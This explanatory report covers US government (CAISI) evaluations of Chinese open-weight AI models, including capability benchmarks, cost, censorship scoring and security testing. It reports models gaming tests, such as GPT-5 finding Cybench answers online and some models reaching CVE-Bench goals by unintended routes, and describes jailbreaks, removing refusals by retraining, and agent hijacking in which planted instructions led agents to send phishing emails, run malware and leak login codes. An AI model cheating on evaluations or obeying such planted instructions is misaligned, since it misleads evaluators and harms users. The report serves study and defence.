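# Public US government evaluation of Chinese open-weight AI models

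## Open-weight models, CAISI and the instruction to publish

Since September 2025, the United States government has tested AI models from Chinese developers and published the results online. The tests are run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI's reports cover how capable the models are, how easily an attacker can misuse or subvert them, how closely their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) line, and how widely people use them. US agencies call these systems PRC models, after the People's Republic of China. Governments classify much of what they learn about a rival's technology, but anyone can read CAISI's findings, including the models' developers.

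### Open weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. Whoever has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, defines open-weight models as those anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters of closed-weight models stay private, and users can reach these models only through interfaces the developer controls. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but its strongest models are closed, as are those of Anthropic and Google.

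The risks of using a PRC model depend on how people use it. When someone types into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers, which produce the answer. An API (application programming interface) lets a company's software send requests to the developer's servers, and the company pays for each one. In both cases the developer can store the text, filter it, change the model at any time or close the account. A company that downloads the weights runs the model on its own or rented machines, so the developer receives none of the text and cannot switch the copy off. The copy still has whatever training put into the weights, including the model's skills, refusals and political slant. Running a downloaded copy therefore addresses concerns about data flowing to China but not about how the model behaves.

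Access to a model also affects how thoroughly it can be tested. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of their usual tests, a limit the institutes attribute to how K3 was hosted.

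A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, because other people hold copies and can make more. Taking down the original file only stops new downloads from that page. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the CCP, compares this with equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. Network equipment has a physical location, but companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing it can then take months. The committee was arguing for legislation and chose an alarming comparison, but the technical point does not depend on that comparison.

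A government tester who finds a flaw in a closed model can tell the developer privately, and the developer can correct the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't correct the copies people have already downloaded, and nobody has a full list of who is running them. A public notice is one of the few warnings that could reach those users.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and agent hijacking

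Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks such as writing malware. Some are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. Others are filters that run outside the model and check requests and answers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee said that training away the refusals of a recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI (2026) similarly warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

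A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so resistance to jailbreaks matters most when a company offers the model to the public as a service, where users can prompt it but cannot alter it.

Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model that uses software tools for tasks such as reading email, browsing websites or running code on the user's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent may follow them, sending the user's private data to the attacker or running malicious code. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.

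CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, those at or near the leading edge of ability. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though the number of successes varied sharply between models. So when CAISI finds that a PRC model is easier to hijack than an American one, the difference is one of degree.

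### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering, and it came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek released the weights for free under a license that allowed commercial use. It had reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure excluded earlier research and hardware purchases, but it was still startlingly low compared with what American laboratories were spending. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

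R1's release mattered politically because it challenged two beliefs in Washington. Officials had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to keep Chinese developers well behind, and R1 suggested that the gap was narrower than they had thought. Many had also assumed that the rest of the world would build on American models, but R1 was a capable Chinese model available for free. In its first report on DeepSeek, CAISI found that downloads of the company's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The increase partly reflects a low starting point, since few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before then.

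A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI (which still had its earlier name) tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. This is one participant's account, but it fits the public record, which shows that the government published its first evaluation of any DeepSeek model eight months after R1's release.

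### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 (House Science Committee hearing charter, 2026). The institute tested models mostly by arrangement with the companies that made them. According to NIST, the institute's work included testing models before their release, jointly with its British counterpart, and writing draft guidance on evaluating and reducing AI risks.

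Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change of name and mission on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and it gave CAISI a new list of tasks. The tasks that continued its earlier work included making voluntary agreements with AI developers, helping to write voluntary standards, and leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

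CAISI was also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. It was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a developer or an intruder can trigger later. It was also to represent US interests abroad against foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore both evaluates Chinese models and promotes American ones, and both roles are relevant to interpreting its evaluations.

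Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Later events partly support both views. CAISI still tests American models before release, and in 2026 it signed agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the president's plan for AI. The evaluations of PRC models follow directly from the tasks added in June 2025, and CAISI can do them without an agreement with the developer when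 the weights are free to download.

Lutnick's statement applies the word "unclassified" to the testing of dangerous capabilities but does not repeat it in the items about adversaries' systems. Even if the word covers those items too, an agency can withhold an unclassified document indefinitely, as apparently happened with the first tests of R1.

### What the AI Action Plan told CAISI to do

Seven weeks later, on July 23, 2025, the White House issued *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, recommends that CAISI "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of frontier models" from the PRC. The evaluations are to cover whether the models repeat CCP talking points and whether they censor. This recommendation appears in a chapter on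 free speech and American values, beside a proposal that the government should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

A different chapter, on national security risks, gives CAISI the broader assignment of working with national security agencies to "evaluate and assess potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. These evaluations are to include the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, much as in Lutnick's list. Another item lists CAISI among the bodies that are to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, together with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the White House's security and science staff. Neither passage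 mentions publishing. The plan thus gives CAISI both public work and a part in work that would normally stay inside the government.

The same document supports open-weight models in general. It says they suit startups, which can use them without depending on a closed provider, and organizations whose data are too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it calls for leading open models "founded on American values". CAISI's evaluations of PRC models are therefore part of a policy that accepts open release but objects to the models' country of origin.

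The White House gave the instruction to publish before anyone knew what the tests would show, so officials who wanted to release an evaluation no longer had to argue for it each time. But the words "as appropriate" left the decision to the Commerce Department, and the clause covered only propaganda and censorship. When the department released its first report, CAISI described the plan as directing it to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC", omitting both the qualifier and the limit on subject. The report covered capability, cost, security flaws, censorship and adoption. The department itself chose to publish the security findings, on a broad reading of its instructions.

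CAISI's practice since then suggests that it now publishes its evaluations routinely and with less delay. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published in mid-December. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published on May 1 (CAISI, 2026). It released its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out one week after the model did. The subjects have also changed. CAISI's key findings for GLM-5.2 concern capability, safeguards and security, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. Neither list of findings mentions censorship, the only subject on which the plan had called for publication.

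### The publications from September 2025 to November 2026

CAISI produced most of the documents in the table, one of them jointly with the British institute. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American developer Anthropic, dates CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 to September 17, 2026. A search in early December 2026 found no later CAISI evaluation of a PRC model.

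The two remaining documents come from other parts of the government. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The House committees' report followed a seven-month investigation and has a classified annex.

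| Date | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1: capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| December 12, 2025 | CAISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking: capability, censorship, adoption |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro: capability |
| July 17, 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2: capability, safeguards, security |
| July 23, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3: hacking ability (preliminary) |
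| September 17, 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3: hacking ability |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Advisory on the copying of US models by Chinese developers |
| November 20, 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP | Use and risks of PRC models in the US economy, with a classified annex |

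## The first DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025

CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on September 30, 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a government agency. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones, cost more to use, were more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks, and repeated more CCP claims. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak even when compared with an American open-weight model, but the cost conclusion is based on a single pair of models.

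### Models, benchmarks and hosting

The three DeepSeek models were R1, the reasoning model from January 2025; R1-0528, an update from that May; and V3.1, an August model that could answer with or without lengthy reasoning. CAISI compared them with four reference models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were among the strongest models on sale at the time, and GPT-5 mini was a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5. The closest American counterpart to DeepSeek's models was gpt-oss. It is open-weight, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents it as a reasoning model for agents that search the web and run code.

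CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private sets it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the vendors' APIs. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to the downloadable models, not to DeepSeek's app or any filters DeepSeek applies on its own servers.

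### Performance

The hacking and programming benchmarks require a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests. In each, the model must find a secret string by breaking into a practice system or examining its files. In CVE-Bench, the model must exploit a known flaw in software running on a test server. SWE-bench Verified has about 500 real bugs from open-source programs, and a model succeeds when its fix passes automated tests.

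The other benchmarks in the table consist of questions. MMLU-Pro covers general academic knowledge, MMMLU covers similar subjects in many languages, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and SMT and OTIS-AIME cover competition mathematics. These scores are percentages of tasks solved, and CAISI listed them in December 2025, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
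|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
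| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

CAISI's summary put the best US model's lead in software engineering and hacking at "over 20% more tasks", but the lead was much larger in hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 11.9 percentage points, or 22% more tasks solved. On each hacking benchmark, the leading US model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range as 20% to 80%. The models were almost level on general knowledge.

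GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight of these benchmarks, but V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss on six, losing only on hacking. A company choosing between these two downloadable models in September 2025 would have had good reason to pick DeepSeek for most kinds of work. Apart from DeepSeek's hacking scores against GPT-5, little in the table supports Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claim that it was "trailing far behind". DeepSeek was also improving quickly, and its SWE-bench score more than doubled between R1 in January and V3.1 in August.

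Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, a newsletter on open models, questioned the accuracy of CAISI's programming scores. They found CAISI's numbers for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a third question set close to those DeepSeek had published, but its SWE-bench Verified scores were far from the results that others in the field accepted. Scores on agent tasks depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results, and on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the tester allows the model.

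In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributed this to differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. The best reply to Lambert and Brand is that a strict set-up also lowers American models' scores, so the ranking can be right even if the absolute scores are too low. This is only a partial answer, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. That possibility makes the 12-point gap in programming much less reliable than the gaps of 30 points or more in hacking.

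CAISI itself found a different weakness in the hacking results when it searched its old test logs for cheating, meaning cases where a model got credit without solving the intended problem. It reported in November 2025 that GPT-5 had found answers to Cybench puzzles online in three instances, and that it found no such case for R1 or R1-0528. Even if those were three separate puzzles out of 40, they would explain only 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

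On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 and several OpenAI models sometimes produced the required effect on the server without using the intended flaw. CAISI did not name GPT-5 among them, and GPT-5 scored within about a point of Opus 4, so cheating probably does not explain the American lead there either. The small number of tasks is a bigger concern. CAISI's log review covered 15 CVE-Bench tasks, so each task is worth almost seven points, and a 30-point lead is a difference of only four or five tasks.

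In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who builds and publishes models without the usual refusals, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He objected to its private benchmarks, arguing that tests nobody else can run are advocacy and not science. Outsiders cannot check a private score, but evaluators keep benchmarks private because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and then score well without the underlying skill. CAISI also used public tests, including Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, which anyone with the hardware can rerun on DeepSeek's weights. The gap on the public Cybench is about as large as the gap on CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, which counts against the suspicion that CAISI produced the gap by choosing secret questions.

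### The cost comparison

CAISI found that one US reference model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. This was its most surprising finding, because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap.

The result is possible because developers charge by the token, so the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 300,000 tokens on a task, for a total of 30 cents. A second model costs $1.50 per million but needs only 130,000 tokens, so the same task costs 19.5 cents, or 35% less, although the price per token is 50% higher. Reasoning models differ widely in how much they write before answering. Agents add to the difference, because a model that takes more steps has to reread its earlier work more times. Ticong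 reports that GPT-5 mini was cheaper once CAISI counted retries and tool use.

Hartford objected that CAISI alleged a higher cost "per token" and gave no method. Hartford misread the claim, which was about the cost of completing tasks. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI did explain that it had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and it acknowledged that the match was imperfect.

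CAISI described its 2026 cost comparison in more detail than the 2025 one, which may have used a different method. In 2026, it first excluded every US model that performed significantly worse than the Chinese model on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. It then compared the two models' average cost on the tasks both had solved, using the developers' own token prices. This keeps the work the same for both models, but it leaves out what customers pay for failed attempts, which would favor whichever model fails more often or more expensively.

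Comparing V3.1 with GPT-5 mini on cost is reasonable, since a buyer who needs only V3.1's level of ability has no reason to pay for GPT-5. But CAISI's two most prominent commercial findings therefore concern different American products. The large performance leads belonged to GPT-5 and Opus 4, while the saving came from using GPT-5 mini, so a customer could not get both from the same model. CAISI's summary also used the plural, implying that DeepSeek models in general cost more than comparable American ones, although CAISI had compared only V3.1 with GPT-5 mini.

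Developers' list prices are also an incomplete guide to the cost of using an open-weight model. Other companies can host V3.1 and set their own prices. An organization that runs the model itself pays for hardware and electricity, so its cost per task depends largely on how heavily it uses its machines.

The finding no longer held in May 2026, when CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Because costs vary this much by task, a customer who mainly wants help with programming may see the opposite of what the average suggests.

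### What "12 times more likely" means

For the hijacking test, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted instructions from an imaginary attacker in the material they had to read. CAISI reported that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and passed on users' login details in the simulation.

Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models GPT-5 and Opus 4. This ratio alone is a poor measure of the danger, because it would be the same whether the two rates were 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. An agent that follows 60% of malicious instructions is too dangerous to be given access to an email account.

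Press accounts give some of the underlying rates, though for DeepSeek models other than R1-0528. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for US models. Daily Security Review reports that in one set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model wrote none. Both accounts report CAISI's numbers secondhand. The rates suggest that the large ratio reflects frequent failures by DeepSeek's models, not just division by a very small number.

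It is less certain how well the American models' low rates would hold up against a determined attacker. In earlier tests with AgentDojo, an openly available framework for hijacking tests, CAISI found that an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI wrote new attacks specifically for the updated model, the success rate rose sharply. Developers can train a model to recognize familiar attacks, so a test that uses only those will overstate the model's security. If the DeepSeek evaluation relied on familiar attacks, the twelvefold difference it found is probably larger than the one an inventive attacker would find.

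The ranking of the models is more certain than the multiple. In the hijacking competition described earlier, where every model failed at least once, CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, while the reverse was not true. Better resistance therefore seems to be a general property of a model, not just familiarity with particular attacks.

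CAISI has also broken into American products. OpenAI says CAISI got past the protections in its ChatGPT Agent by combining two ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

Companies that build agents on DeepSeek's weights have to add their own protection. They can limit which tools the agent may use, require a person to approve payments or outgoing messages, and scan incoming documents for hidden commands. CAISI's rates indicate how much protection these companies need to add.

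### Jailbreaks: 94% against 8%

CAISI also gave the models openly malicious requests, on topics including harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime, and used a common jailbreak to get around their refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of these requests and the US reference models to 8%. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, which do not quite match CAISI's summary, perhaps because they cover other DeepSeek models or separate categories of request. These rates do not show whether the responses would have been of real use to a criminal.

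Other researchers have obtained much lower rates for the same DeepSeek models. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), R1-0528 complied with 30% of 120 undisguised harmful requests and 39.6% of a separate set of 96 requests rewritten with various jailbreaking tactics. V3.1 complied with 34.4% of the rewritten requests, or 25% when it reasoned before answering. These tests used different requests, tactics and scoring from CAISI's, so they do not refute its 94% figure, but they do show that the figure applies to one technique and is not a general compliance rate for R1-0528.

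The contrast with 8% is more reliable than either number alone, because CAISI used the same technique on the DeepSeek and American models. But American developers may have trained their models against a jailbreak that had become common, which would make this test easy for them. The requests without a jailbreak in *FlagEval Findings Report* avoid that problem and still expose a weakness in DeepSeek's training. R1-0528 scored 75% on those about cybercrime, although there were only 20 of them.

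Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and attributed this to the company having spent less on safety training. That may well be right, but it does not help a business decide whether to offer the model to customers. It does imply that the weakness is fixable, and later evidence supports this. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured a jailbreak success rate of 9.6% against DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to V3.1, so DeepSeek could evidently train a fairly resistant model by then. It also released a much less resistant sister model, V3.2-Speciale, for which the rate was 45.3%.

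Outsiders can retrain the weights to strengthen refusals as well as to remove them. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version that the Chinese company Huawei produced with Zhejiang University. Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats.

### Weights, filters and the missing comparisons

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1, calls the filters that run outside the model a "risk control system". DeepSeek tested jailbreaks by attaching instructions from a collection of 2,232 templates to unsafe questions. It found that R1 and OpenAI's o1 both relied heavily on such filters. With them, the overall rejection rate was 79.8% for R1 and 87.3% for o1. DeepSeek also wrote that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones, because a locally run copy has no risk control system.

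So DeepSeek had already acknowledged the kind of weakness that CAISI measured. CAISI got its 94% figure by running R1-0528's weights without a filter, so customers of DeepSeek's own service might have seen more refusals. Users normally reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through the developers' servers, which may also apply filters outside the model. Unless the developer turns those filters off for a test, the tester measures the model and the filters together. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% could therefore come from comparing a model alone with a model plus its filters.

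CAISI could also run gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, as bare weights without outside filters. According to the full report, DeepSeek's models helped with a majority of the malicious requests under the jailbreak, while the American models, explicitly including gpt-oss, did not. So a lack of outside filters cannot account for most of the jailbreak gap, which comes mainly from what the developers trained into the weights.

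The factor of 12 for hijacking applies only to GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI wrote that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, which is a much weaker claim. A company that rejected R1-0528 because of the hijacking result and installed gpt-oss instead might have gained little protection against hijacking. To get the full benefit, it would have had to switch to a closed American service and send its data to the provider's servers.

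Hartford complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, and argued that including them would have shown a weakness of open models in general. Hartford also criticized gpt-oss as very easy to jailbreak but overlooked that CAISI had tested it. Hartford has a point about Llama, an American open-weight model that did about as badly as DeepSeek's R1 in jailbreaking tests. In early 2025 the networking company Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking attack on R1 using 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection. R1 complied with practically all of them, Gizmodo reported, but Llama 3.1 had failed 96% of the time in similar tests, compared with about a quarter for o1.

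Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so comparing R1-0528 with the newest American open model was defensible, but a single model is weak evidence for a claim about American models in general. CAISI's results support the claim that OpenAI had trained its open-weight model to resist a common jailbreak and that DeepSeek had not. They do not show that the developer's nationality explains the difference, which a comparison including Llama, Mistral and several Chinese developers could have tested.

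Hartford's broadest charge was that CAISI had failed to distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights on one's own machine; and renting the model from a host outside China. CAISI tested the weights, so its results apply to the second and third situations but don't show where the app sends its data. Hartford also stressed that CAISI had presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights, and nothing in CAISI's published findings contradicts this. CAISI found that outsiders can easily misuse or mislead the models, but it did not find that DeepSeek had built them to act against their users.

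But Hartford went too far in concluding that a local copy poses no security threat because it sends nothing over the network. This is true of a model that only produces text on an isolated computer. A hijacked agent with access to email can send out the user's passwords even when the model runs locally.

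## How the government measured Chinese state censorship in DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish specifically on whether Chinese models censor and repeat Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the US reference models. In November 2025, it ran a larger version of the test on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that the results depended heavily on the language of the question. Independent researchers have since confirmed that Chinese models favor Beijing's positions more than American models do, but they disagree about how much the language matters and whether the bias is growing.

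### Questions, talking points and scores

The government was running tests of this kind before CAISI published any. A July 2025 Reuters story, which The Standard ran as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, described an internal memo on the tests. Officials from the State and Commerce Departments were asking models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They recorded whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely the answer followed Beijing's line. One State Department official said the results might eventually be published to raise the alarm.

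CAISI did not name the agencies that helped build its private benchmarks in its announcement, but based on the memo, the State Department is the most likely partner for the political questions. According to Daily Security Review, the 190 questions covered Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and the models gave free-form answers.

CAISI scored the answers against a list of CCP talking points, which it calls narrative flags. Its CCP alignment score is the average percentage of these talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set.

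Suppose a model is asked whether China has detained Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps, and the list for that question has four talking points: no evidence of camps exists, the sites are vocational schools, the accusations are Western inventions, and government policy has brought the region stability. An answer that asserts the first and last scores 50%. One that sets out the evidence for the camps and mentions Beijing's denial only as a denial should score zero. Over 190 questions, each answer at 50% adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the average, so a model would need about 46 such answers to reach 12%.

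The score is therefore the share of talking points that a model repeats, not the share of its answers that contain propaganda. If every question had eight talking points and a model repeated one in each answer, it would score 12.5%, even though every answer contained propaganda. Press accounts have not clearly distinguished the two measures.

A simple count of talking points also gives a zero both to a model that refuses to discuss the camps and to one that answers frankly. Yet CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, with higher numbers meaning more censorship. The State and Commerce officials had avoided this problem by recording engagement separately.

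It is hard to judge consistently whether a long answer endorses a claim or merely reports it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used a Google model to rate answers for party slant, and found that human and AI graders agreed only 54–57% of the time on a related eight-category task. Its ratings are therefore useful for ranking models but not as exact measurements, and small differences in CCP alignment scores call for the same caution.

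### DeepSeek's results

Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with Chinese Communist Party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the US models.

These rates roughly account for the "four times" in CAISI's summary. V3.1 averages 8.5% over the two languages, 3.4 times an American rate of 2.5%. CAISI's multiple covers DeepSeek's models as a group, and including R1-0528, which CAISI later described as the most censored PRC model it had tested, would raise the average. For a company whose customers write in English, the gap of two or three percentage points matters more than the fourfold ratio.

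The American models scored above zero, possibly in part because of their training data. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were friendlier to Beijing when questioned in Chinese than when questioned in English. Chinese state media publish a great deal and censors delete much of what contradicts it, so any model trained on Chinese web pages learns from text skewed toward the state's position. The American rate is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the party line a model picks up when its developer has no duty to promote it.

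R1-0528's high score fits earlier evidence. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cited data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. On sensitive questions, it consistently gave template answers in the style of state media. The government memo had also reported more signs of censorship in each new version of the Chinese models. But V3.1, released three months after R1-0528, was evidently less censored, so the trend was not steady.

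### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. To evaluate it, CAISI added questions and talking points to its set and tested in four languages, comparing Kimi with GPT-5, R1, R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Kimi aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, and with 7% in English. CAISI called the model "minimally censored" in Spanish and Arabic.

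CAISI warned against comparing these scores with the September ones because the questions had changed, so Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% do not show that Kimi was twice as censored. The comparison between languages is sound because it uses the same model and the same test. A company offering a Kimi-based assistant in Singapore would expose its Chinese-speaking customers to far more of the party line than its English-speaking customers.

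The rest of the evaluation covered ability and adoption. CAISI judged Kimi to be the most capable PRC model when it was released, but "only a modest improvement" over DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, and its last column gives the higher of GPT-5's and Opus 4's scores.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | Best US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
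| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

CAISI named hacking and mathematics as the areas where the improvement was particularly modest, which is odd because Kimi's three largest gains are in those areas. But the benchmarks are small. The gain of almost 14 points on CVE-Bench is about two tasks, and the gain on OTIS-AIME is two problems out of 30. Kimi's lead over GPT-5 on SMT is less than one problem. Kimi beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, and CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier.

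A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as gpt-oss. These counts leave out people who used Kimi through Moonshot's own service or another company's servers.

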